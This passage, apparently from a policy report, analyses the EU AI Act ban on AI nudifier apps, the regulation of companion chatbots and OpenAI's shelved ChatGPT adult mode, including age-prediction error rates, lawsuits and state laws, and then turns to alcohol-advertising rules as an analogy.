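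- **Design test:** the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of using the system, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Under the design test, the ban applies only if the outcome follows from the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions. The outcome must also be reproducible, so one freak result isn't enough, and users must be able to get it without significant technical modification. But the provider complies if its safeguards reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and if it corrects the misuse that people observe or report. A provider whose generator can't make such pictures complies even without safeguards.

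Deployers, the people and organizations that use an AI system in their work, break the ban only when they use a system for the purpose of making the banned material. For example, a magazine that retouches fashion photographs using an AI editor with weak safeguards doesn't break the ban if the editor accidentally produces a nude image.

The ban doesn't cover people who use an app to undress others for personal, non-professional reasons, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes them. Stanciuc therefore overstates the ban in writing that it covers anyone who uses such an app. A student who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photograph may be committing a crime under national law but isn't breaking the AI Act.

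### Where advertising enters

Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends for it, as specified "in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements" and in the technical documentation. The 2026 amendments did not change that definition. An advertisement can therefore be evidence that a product fails the purpose test.

The definition doesn't rank these documents, so a company that advertises nude images of real people can't cancel out the advertisement by forbidding such images in its terms of use. The word "statements" looks broad enough to include an executive's promotional posts, though no court has applied it to this ban yet.

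Advertising has no other formal role in the ban, and Recitals 10 to 16, which explain the ban, don't mention it. The ban also requires a system that actually makes the material. A seller who falsely advertises undressing but supplies a system that produces only a blurred image therefore hasn't broken the ban, although the false claim may violate consumer law.

Advertising by third parties is harder to cover under the ban, because the definition refers to information that the provider supplies. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 22 members, they found "gateway" pages that link to a nudifier next to the politician's biography, social media accounts or portrait. Someone who only runs such a page neither provides nor uses the AI system, and Shultz and colleagues recommend extending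 the rules to these sites.

The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until January 8, 2027. Guidelines can influence how authorities weigh a company's advertisements against its terms of use, but they don't bind the courts and can't change the definition in the Act.

### Two products under the text

If an app's advertisements promise to undress anyone in a photograph, the app fails the purpose test, because "anyone" includes people who haven't agreed. The advertisements are enough to establish this, so the authority doesn't need to examine the app's filters.

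A more careful seller would advertise "AI undressing" and make users tick a box to confirm that the person in the picture consents. It could then argue that the app's purpose is to make consensual nudes, which are legal. Recital 12 makes that argument difficult. Under it, systems intended for intimate pictures should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent, and a tick from the uploader is weak evidence of that. Even if the seller won the argument about purpose, the app would almost certainly fail the design test, because nonconsensual use of an undressing app is highly foreseeable.

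Suppose a company sells a general image editor and advertises it as daring. People use it to change backgrounds and clean up holiday photographs, but its filters are weak, and a plain request to remove someone's clothes usually works. The word "daring" doesn't name a use, and a court would struggle to infer from it an intention to make nudes of people who haven't consented. The editor therefore probably passes the purpose test.

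The image editor still fails the design test, regardless of how it is advertised. Users upload pictures of real people, the editor can draw naked bodies, and the same request works repeatedly without any change to the software. The outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, and the filters don't reliably prevent it. According to Köver, the ban in such a case applies to the part of the system that generates the banned content, so a chatbot's maker wouldn't necessarily have to withdraw the whole product.

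The table varies the advertising and the filters separately.

| Product | Purpose test | Design test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| App that offers to undress anyone | Fails | Almost certainly fails | Banned |
| "Daring" editor with weak filters | Probably passes | Fails | Banned |
| "Family-friendly" editor with the same weak filters | Passes | Fails | Banned |
| "Daring" editor with strong filters | Probably passes | Passes | Allowed |

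A slogan could still hurt the company with weak filters, because after advertising the editor as daring, it would have trouble arguing that it never foresaw the misuse. A button labeled "Spicy" is arguably a user-facing function as well as marketing. But this only adds evidence for a conclusion that the design already supports. Some US doctrines also infer a seller's intent from its marketing. The EU's design test goes further because it doesn't require intent.

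### How good the safeguards must be

The design test depends heavily on the words "reasonable and adequate", which are vague for a rule with such large fines. If a filter stops 99% of attempts to undress real people and users make a million attempts, 10,000 images get through. The Act sets no acceptable failure rate, so the provider can't tell from its text whether this filter is good enough.

Recital 12 gives some guidance by listing measures a provider could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. It treats safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art, demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, and withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them. A fixed maximum failure rate would be easier to follow but would soon be out of date.

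This standard matters for companies that sell AI products on looser restraint, because the state of the art depends on what other companies' safeguards can do. For this one kind of image, having weaker safeguards than comparable products is itself a legal risk, and the risk grows whenever competitors improve theirs.

Some supporters of the ban worried that it would demand too much. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the human rights organization AlgorithmWatch, argued that nobody can guarantee that users won't get around a safeguard, and that users share ways to do it in online forums. They wanted companies to be liable only if they fail to take adequate precautions. For open models, which anyone can download and alter, they wanted whoever removes the safeguards to be liable instead of the original developer.

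The final text largely reflects both requests. Köver reports that someone who makes targeted changes to an open model, such as removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as a new system. Under Recital 12, open release is also a factor in deciding what corrections a provider can reasonably make, which is sensible because a developer can't recall a model from other people's computers.

Users can switch off the filter on some open image models by editing a line or two of code. The regulation doesn't specify whether such a small change is a "significant technical modification". If it isn't, the original developer might be responsible for what the unfiltered model produces.

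### Doubts about enforcement

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The websites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Their main response to the law appeared to be adding checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent.

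That is only weak evidence that the ban will fail, since no authority could have completed a case within hours. It does suggest that the ban didn't scare the sites' operators into leaving, even though the regulation had been public since July.

Proving a violation may also be hard. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. None rejected it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This method harmed nobody, but it can't establish a breach of point (ba), which protects only identifiable real people. A site could say it screens real photographs more carefully. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full visibility into how the sites process uploads or a legally protected way to test them with real photographs that people have donated.

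The regulation divides enforcement between the EU and its member states. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same company or corporate group. The Commission also supervises systems embedded in the largest online platforms. Grok should qualify on both grounds. National authorities supervise most other systems, including small sites that run on someone else's model. At least two of the sites Mantzarlis examined sent photographs to a model they labeled as Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

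So national authorities are responsible for many of the sellers that are hardest to find, and some authorities are better prepared than others. Germany gave the job to its federal network regulator, along with more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to a press report that Köver cites. But The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in late November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

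Small sellers also risk smaller fines than the headline figure. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that fines for small and medium-sized companies are capped at the lower of the two amounts, not the higher. A site with an annual turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €140,000. An order to leave the EU market would be more serious, if an authority could enforce it.

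Regulators may do better by pressing the companies that nudifiers depend on. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, a press release from the day the ban began, announced formal questions to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta about how these apps reach users. Those companies have offices, lawyers and a lot to lose in Europe, and the Commission can question them under the Digital Services Act, as it is already doing with X. Shultz and colleagues also want to impose checks on payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. Victims don't have to wait for a regulator to act, since individuals and organizations can submit complaints or go directly to court.

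### Whether existing law was enough

Vergnolle's doubt about passing a new rule has some basis, because EU laws already applied to these images. Besides the Digital Services Act and privacy law, a 2024 directive requires member states to make it a crime to create and publish sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, although they have until June 2027 to comply.

Shultz and colleagues give three reasons why the existing rules fall short. The rules take effect only after the harm has occurred, they rely on victims to find and report the images, and their strongest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based abroad.

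Their audit gives some support to this argument, though less than its headline result suggests. They describe one in six women in the European Parliament as depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it, but they found manipulated sexual images online for only eight members, all women. Many of the other findings were leftover search results, some for material that may have been removed or may never have existed.

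The older laws also tend to regulate the person who publishes an image or the platform that spreads it. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann supported the new ban largely because it holds the companies behind the tools responsible. A nudifier that delivers its pictures privately to one customer may never put anything on a platform, so the case for a new rule is strong for these apps.

The new ban adds less for Grok's account on X, which the Digital Services Act already covered, than for Grok's standalone app, which the older law may not cover. Even with the ban in force, under recital 32, regulators should start with the platform's own risk assessment when an AI system is embedded in a very large platform. That won't help much with X, because its published assessments left Grok out.

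## Adult modes and companion chatbots

The EU ban on undressing systems protects people who never agreed to appear in an image. Sexual or romantic conversation with a chatbot usually involves only the user, so the main worries are that minors will use it and that adults will come to depend on it. OpenAI planned to add erotica to ChatGPT as an option for adults, while other companies have built products around an artificial friend or partner.

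### OpenAI's plan for an adult mode

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, under a principle to "treat adult users like adults". Altman said OpenAI had kept ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and could now relax the restrictions because it had better tools. Two months earlier, as Fortune (2025) noted, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that their son had discussed methods with ChatGPT.

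OpenAI's planned adult mode was more modest than Grok's "Spicy" mode. It would have been limited to text, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. That limit avoids the danger of sexual pictures of real people, but users can still become attached to a text-only chatbot.

OpenAI's own advisers objected on that ground. In January 2026 the company briefed its council on wellbeing and AI, a group of eight researchers and other experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that they unanimously opposed the plan. They warned that erotica could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member, citing people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked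 creating a "sexy suicide coach". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* adds that advisers feared compulsive use.

The council could only advise, and OpenAI kept working on the mode. It had already missed the December date, and it later missed a second target, the first quarter of 2026. In late March the Financial Times reported that the company had put the project on hold indefinitely. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* attributes the decision to concerns among the advisers, investors and staff.

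OpenAI said it put ChatGPT's adult mode on hold partly because it wanted research on the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely* says the company also wanted to put core upgrades first. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotica.

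OpenAI shelved its adult mode without a regulator ordering it to. It had a large mainstream business to protect, and its investors could see that erotica might damage that business. A company that has built its brand on loose restrictions has less to lose from such a launch, so the same pressures probably won't restrain it as much.

### What a 12% error rate would mean

OpenAI intended to keep minors out mainly with age prediction, software that estimates from a person's account and behavior whether they are under 18. It began introducing the system in January 2026. Engadget reports that the software was at one point mistaking minors for adults about 12% of the time.

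If one million minors use the service, that error gives 120,000 of them access to the adult mode. The Decoder puts ChatGPT's weekly users under 18 at 100 million, which would mean 12 million minors with access. Most of them might never look for erotica, and OpenAI may have improved the software since. But a minor whom the software had classed as an adult wouldn't need any skill or a false document to get in.

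The Next Web (2026) gives the error as about 10%, but describes it as the share of all users whom the system might misclassify, which is a different quantity. Most ChatGPT users are adults, so an overall error of 10% could consist mostly of adults mistaken for minors, and would be of little use in estimating how many minors get in.

The software in effect gives each account a score, and OpenAI has to choose how high the score must be for someone to be treated as an adult. A higher cutoff keeps out more minors but also blocks more adults. OpenAI hasn't published the share of adults it blocks, so the figures below are invented to show this trade-off. They are based on eight adult users for each minor, a cutoff at which 5% of adults fail the check and 12% of minors pass it, and scores that follow bell curves of equal width for minors and adults.

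| Minors taken for adults | Minors let in, per million | Adults taken for minors | Adults blocked, per 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 120,000 | 5% | 400,000 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 12% | 960,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 31% | About 2.5 million |

Cutting the error rate among minors from 12% to 5% blocks eight more adults for each extra minor kept out. Cutting it from 5% to 1% blocks about 38 more adults for each extra minor. Different assumptions would change these numbers, but the number of adults blocked per extra minor kept out would normally still rise as the cutoff got stricter. Only better software or better information about users can lower the error rates for both adults and minors at once.

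Adults who are blocked by mistake can regain access, but they must prove their age to an outside company. According to Particle.news, adults complained that the system had misclassified them, and OpenAI let them correct the error through Persona, an age-verification company.

OpenAI could also have ignored its age prediction and required proof of age from everyone who wanted the adult mode. Many people would read Altman's phrase "verified adults" that way. Far fewer minors would get through, and adults with no interest in erotica would never have to show a document. But the company or its contractor would hold a list of identified people who had asked for sexual content.

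OpenAI now uses age prediction to move teenagers to a separate version of ChatGPT. This version, introduced in August 2026, avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is enrolling every user under 18 whom it can detect. Any teenager it fails to detect gets the ordinary version. The teen version may also fail to protect those who are enrolled. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that in tests by Common Sense Media, its guardrails did not work as OpenAI had promised.

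### The Character.AI lawsuits

Character.AI lets people talk with characters that other users have created, including imitation therapists, fictional heroes and romantic partners. The company marketed closeness with these characters more than looser restrictions. It advertised characters that feel alive but filtered explicit material, and many users complained about the filter.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February at 14, after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia argued that the app was defectively designed and that the company had released it to children without adequate protection. She included Google because of its close ties to the company, whose founders it had rehired.

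The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. That left open whether the First Amendment protects chatbots, though people often describe the ruling as deciding that it doesn't. Conway also accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech.

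Conway's second ruling may matter more for regulation. The defendants argued that the app was a service and therefore outside product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries that defective goods cause. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, such as the lack of a proper age check, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

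A persona is hard to place on either side of that line. A character's declaration of love looks like expression because it consists of words. But a company that trains its model to sound devoted, or to keep users talking, has made a design choice that affects millions of conversations. If courts treat that choice as expression, rules on persona design will face a much stricter constitutional test than rules on age checks or crisis alerts.

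No higher court will answer that question in Garcia's case, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the suit, along with others from families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app had contributed to a death, and Conway's rulings don't bind other judges. The suits did put pressure on Character.AI, which adopted its own audience rule in November 2025, barring under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

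States have also sued under consumer protection law. Utah sued Snap in June 2025 over My AI, the chatbot in Snapchat, and Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, accusing it of putting profit ahead of children's safety. Consumer protection law is useful against this kind of product because it can cover misleading assurances about safety as well as unfair practices, and the state doesn't have to show that the company advertised anything sexual.

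### Italy's fine on the maker of Replika

Replika offers each user one artificial companion, which its developer, Luka, has advertised as an AI "who cares". Unlike Character.AI, Luka sold sexual content directly, offering erotic role-play to paying users and promoting it in social media advertisements.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. It was worried about children and emotionally fragile people, and it found that Luka's app had no working age check and didn't block users even when they said they were minors. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data and had an inadequate privacy policy. Luka had also claimed to exclude minors without any means of doing so, and the Garante found the age check it later added was still deficient.

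Those findings did not make erotic role-play or its advertising unlawful. Privacy law here limits who can use the product only indirectly, because a company that says its product is for adults must be able to tell who is an adult. That helps in Europe, where all companies need a legal basis to handle personal data. The United States has no equivalent general privacy law, so its states have written laws specifically for companion chatbots.

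### What New York and California require

New York's companion law, the first of these, has applied since November 5, 2025, as State of New York's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) records. It has two main duties, which cover users of every age:

1. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and must refer that user to a crisis service.
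2. It must state that the user isn't communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if the interaction continues.

The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation. The law doesn't restrict sexual or romantic content at all.

Advertising helps determine which products the law covers. State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A seller that advertises an artificial girlfriend therefore can't use the exemption. Marketing the same product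 as a productivity tool wouldn't be enough either, because the exemption also depends on what the seller designed it for.

ChatGPT has a plausible claim to the exemption. An adult mode would have weakened that claim, particularly if OpenAI had advertised it, but the word "primarily" would still have allowed the company to argue that most people use ChatGPT for work and research.

California's SB 243 has applied since January 1, 2026. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, calls it the first comprehensive state effort to regulate companion chatbots for minors. Under the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), an operator must take these steps:

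1. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, disclose that it is artificial.
2. Maintain and publish a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. Without a protocol, the operator may not let the chatbot talk to users.
3. Tell users it knows to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break.
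4. Take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or directly telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct.
5. Warn all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.
6. From July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on its protocols and the number of crisis referrals.

California's law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, regardless of how they are marketed. It exempts bots used only for tasks such as customer service or technical help. ChatGPT would have trouble qualifying for that exemption, because people use it for many other things. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

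SB 243 would have done little about the mode OpenAI planned. Step 4 covers explicit images and directly urging a minor to engage in sexual conduct, so an erotic story written for a 15-year-old might not violate it. The protections for minors also apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor. An operator whose age prediction classes a 15-year-old as an adult doesn't know, and one that never checks ages is even less likely to know.

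### The laws that followed

California dealt with the knowledge problem in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents sued OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill with stricter rules in October 2025, saying it might amount to a total ban for minors. SB 1119 had much broader support. The state senate passed it 39–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), and OpenAI endorsed it. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026.

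Under the new law, operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). They must also provide time limits for minors, built-in mental health resources, and safety plans, and alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). Operators that fail to act could be liable. Most California laws take effect on January 1 of the year after signing unless they set another date (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), so this one is probably not yet in force.

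Other states have passed laws quickly. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion laws by mid-2026, though it names only eleven, and reports that comprehensive federal AI legislation remained stalled. All of the laws it describes require crisis protocols and some reminder that the chatbot isn't human. They differ most in their rules for minors. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports that Oregon will require operators to keep chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with underage users, while Washington will require hourly reminders for minors and a protocol for eating disorders.

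Oregon's rule comes closest to regulating a persona. It would apply to a chatbot that tells a 14-year-old it misses them, even if the conversation never becomes sexual. That kind of attachment was central to Garcia's case, and a filter for explicit words wouldn't detect it. The rule will be harder to enforce, because there is no clear line between friendliness and simulated affection.

Many of these laws are not yet in force. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives January 1, 2027, as the effective date for Oregon and Washington, and WashU Law lists July 1, 2027, for Idaho and Nebraska. Tennessee's narrower law already applies. It bans AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

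| Law | Applies from | Marketing | Design | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York companion law | Nov 5, 2025 | Helps decide coverage | Crisis referrals, reminders | No |
| California SB 243 | Jan 1, 2026 | Required warning about minors | Crisis protocol, disclosure | Extra duties for known minors |
| Tennessee SB 1580 | July 1, 2026 | No posing as a licensed professional | Same rule limits the persona | No |
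| Oregon SB 1546 | Jan 1, 2027 | No | Crisis referrals, disclosure | No simulated romance with minors |
| Washington HB 2225 | Jan 1, 2027 | No | Crisis protocol, disclosure | Hourly reminders for minors |
| California SB 1119 | Probably 2027 | No | Safety plans, crisis alerts | Age check or minors' rules for all |

None of the provisions described here stops a company from advertising a companion to adults as uncensored, erotic or free of limits. Only Tennessee's bans a particular kind of claim, false credentials, which the First Amendment doesn't protect in advertising. The "not human" notices limit what a persona can pretend to be, but a chatbot can comply and still act as a devoted lover between reminders.

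### Adult choice and privacy

Adults may legally read and write erotica, and many novels are more explicit than anything OpenAI proposed. A company can refuse to produce it as a commercial choice, but a government needs a strong reason to ban it. Some people use companion chatbots because they are lonely, ill or disabled and find human relationships hard to form. An adult who knows the partner is software may reasonably consider it better than nothing.

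Sudden restrictions can hurt these users too. After the Garante's 2023 order, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika. Many adults described the change as losing a partner, and moderators of a Replika forum posted suicide prevention resources. Luka soon restored the feature for existing customers. Critics can fairly take the reaction as proof of how dependent those users had become. But a regulator that orders a company to change a persona overnight could also cause some of the distress it wants to prevent.

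Age checks pose a greater privacy risk when the content is more sensitive. A companion chatbot can store years of a user's sexual and emotional confessions, unlike a shop that checks an identity document before selling beer. Even when a separate company does the checks, hackers can steal the records it keeps. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed the identity documents of about 70,000 users through an outside contractor, which held them largely because of disputes over users' ages.

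In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court nevertheless upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages, and treated the burden on adults as incidental to protecting children. The law covers sites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, so the decision doesn't automatically extend to a general assistant with an optional adult mode. But it makes an age check for erotica much easier to defend than a ban.

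California's new law forces companies either to check everyone's age, which takes some privacy from adults, or to give everyone the minors' version, which limits what adults can do. The operator of a small companion app might well choose the minors' version because age checks cost money. Restrictions meant for children would then also limit what adults can say to the app.

The case for limits is strongest where it doesn't depend on judging adults' tastes. Crisis referrals apply to suicidal adults as much as to suicidal minors, and they don't stop anyone from having a lawful conversation. Keeping minors out of the adult mode is also a widely shared aim, and the advisers' prediction that minors would get in was plausible even before the error rate became public.

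Evidence about dependence among adults is thinner. Fortune cites a survey by Vantage Point Counseling Services in which nearly one in three adults reported at least one intimate or romantic relationship with an AI chatbot. Such a survey can show how common these relationships are among respondents, but not whether chatbots harmed them. Lawsuits describe severe harm in individual cases without showing how often it occurs. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research before launching an adult mode, which was sensible given these gaps, whatever else influenced the decision.

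Regulators also need to treat erotic content and emotional manipulation separately. A chatbot can write a sex scene without pretending to love the reader. An adult mode that only produced fiction on request would carry less risk of dependence than a companion that never mentions sex but messages its user every night. Rules that target explicit words won't cover the companion, even if it makes a lonely person feel guilty for logging off.

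### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*).

Reports differ on when the extra duties begin. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gives the end of November, while Rijo and Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* give the end of December. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, "by January 2027". Four months from August 31 is the end of December, so the November date is a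 month too early, and OpenAI is still in its preparation period in early December.

The designation might not cover an adult mode, because it rests on ChatGPT's ability to search the web, which writing erotica doesn't require. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service. But they also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of search. That reading is somewhat persuasive, since ChatGPT automatically determines when to search and users see a single conversation.

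If the chat function counts, OpenAI would have to assess the risks of a looser mode before launching it, as X should have done with Grok. The assessment would have to cover the concerns about minors and mental wellbeing that OpenAI's advisers raised in private. Outside auditors would check it, although companies select their own auditors, as Olaizola Rosenblat notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (2026).

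OpenAI would also have to give vetted researchers access to internal data. They could ask how often age prediction fails for minors and for adults. The public currently knows this only from press reports about one point in the software's development. These requirements would not forbid erotica for adults, but an error rate of 12% would be hard to defend in a risk assessment that outsiders can examine, and OpenAI would probably have to add a stricter age check for adult mode.

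If the chat function doesn't count, OpenAI could launch the mode in Europe without these steps, although privacy law and the ban on undressing systems would still apply. How OpenAI advertised the mode wouldn't determine whether the chat function counts. Olaizola Rosenblat credits the Commission with looking at what ChatGPT lets people do today, regardless of how OpenAI first designed or marketed it.

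## Alcohol: limits on selling strength and bravado

None of the companion chatbot laws stops a company from telling adults that its product has fewer limits than its rivals'. Alcohol has had rules against roughly this kind of marketing for decades. Governments and drinks companies worried that brewers would compete to sell the strongest beer, or present drinking it as proof of daring, and they wrote rules against both. The best-known American rule, a ban on printing alcohol content on beer labels, lasted nearly 60 years before courts struck it down.

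### The US ban on stating the strength of beer

Congress passed the Federal Alcohol Administration Act in 1935, soon after the end of Prohibition. The Act barred brewers from stating alcohol content on labels unless state law required it. Regulations under the Act also barred words that suggested high strength, such as "extra strength" and "high proof", but let brewers call a beer "low alcohol".

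In 1987 the brewer Coors asked for permission to print the alcohol content of its beer. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms refused, and Coors sued. The government defended the ban as a way to prevent "strength wars", in which brewers compete for customers by making stronger beer. It argued that drinkers who can't see the alcohol content are less likely to choose a beer for its strength, so brewers have less reason to make it stronger.

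All nine justices sided with Coors in the US Supreme Court's *Rubin v. Coors Brewing Co* (1995). Eight of them applied the *Central Hudson* test for limits on advertising:

1. Coors wanted to print accurate figures about a lawful product, so the First Amendment protected its labels.
2. The government had a substantial interest in preventing strength wars. It also claimed an interest in helping the states regulate alcohol, which the Court rejected because states could pass bans of their own.
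3. The ban did not directly advance the interest in preventing strength wars, because other parts of the same scheme worked against it.
4. The ban restricted more speech than necessary, because the government had other ways to discourage strong beer.

The Court relied mostly on the third step. Federal law let brewers state alcohol content in advertisements except in states that prohibited it, and at most 18 did, though the Court thought advertisements would be more effective than labels in a strength war. The law also kept the figure off the labels of beer, the weakest type of drink, but allowed it on spirits and required it on wine above 14%. Brewers could still call their strongest beers "malt liquor", which signaled their strength without a number.

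The government had little evidence to offset these gaps. The lower courts found no credible evidence that printing the alcohol content would start a strength war, and noted that most American beer drinkers cared more about taste and calories. The government credited the ban with restraining such competition, but the Court answered that the absence of strength wars over six decades could have had any number of causes.

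At the fourth step, the Court listed three less restrictive options: capping the alcohol content of beer, prohibiting marketing that emphasizes high strength, or limiting the label ban to malt liquor, which made up about 3% of the market. The Court counted the availability of these options against the ban without ruling that each would be constitutional. Justice Stevens, writing separately, called the ban "an attempt to blindfold the public" and would have allowed Congress to require warnings or cap the strength instead.

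Libation Law Blog's *Why the Government Tried to Keep ABV Off Beer Labels* (2018) points out that the old ban is still in the text of the statute, with a note that it is unconstitutional. Sellers have since used their freedom to advertise strength. Food Politics' *“Energy” drinks* describes a can of Joose, a caffeinated malt drink, that displayed its 9.9% alcohol content in three places. The law didn't require the figure, so the only plausible reason to repeat it was to sell the strength. Because an accurate figure can also be useful to buyers, it is hard to ban this kind of advertising without hiding information.

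A US state that wanted to stop AI companies from advertising "uncensored" chatbots could easily repeat the mistakes of the 1935 beer-labeling law. If it banned the word in advertisements but allowed it in product names, or covered companion apps but exempted general assistants, a court could find that the exemptions defeat the law's purpose. The state would also need evidence that the advertising leads companies to weaken their safeguards or leads users to do harm, since common sense wasn't enough to justify the beer law.

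### The Portman Group code

A British industry code contains a rule much like the Court's second option. Drinks companies set up the Portman Group in 1989, and it published the first version of the code in 1996, largely in response to a controversy over sweet "alcopops", according to *Fit for purpose*, a critical study of the group. The group has since amended the current edition, the sixth, and Brewers Journal's *Portman Group revises Code of Practice* explains that the amendment concerned brand names on merchandise that appeals to children.

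Under the code's Rule 3.2(a), a drink, its packaging and its promotion should not give "undue emphasis" to higher alcoholic strength or intoxicating effect. In the fourth edition, the Portman Group's *Code of Practice* (2011), the rule applied only when strength was a "dominant theme", so it has become stricter. Rule 3.2(b) prohibits any association with bravado, or with violent, aggressive, dangerous, antisocial or illegal behavior.

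Neither rule stops a brewer from printing the alcohol content. The separate British advertising code, which the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies, makes the same distinction more explicitly by allowing an advertisement to state a drink's strength as a fact but not to imply that the strength is a reason to prefer it. The American label ban did almost the opposite, keeping the number off labels while letting brewers signal strength with the words "malt liquor".

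Members of the public and competitors can complain about a product, and an Independent Complaints Panel decides whether it breaks the code. If the producer won't comply, the Portman Group issues a Retailer Alert Bulletin, which asks shops and pubs to stop ordering the product. The group has no legal powers and can't fine anyone, as Osborne Clarke's *New Portman Group guide to digital marketing of alcohol* notes. But its chief executive, Matt Lambert, told Just Drinks that the code applies to members and nonmembers alike and that the bulletin gives it "teeth".

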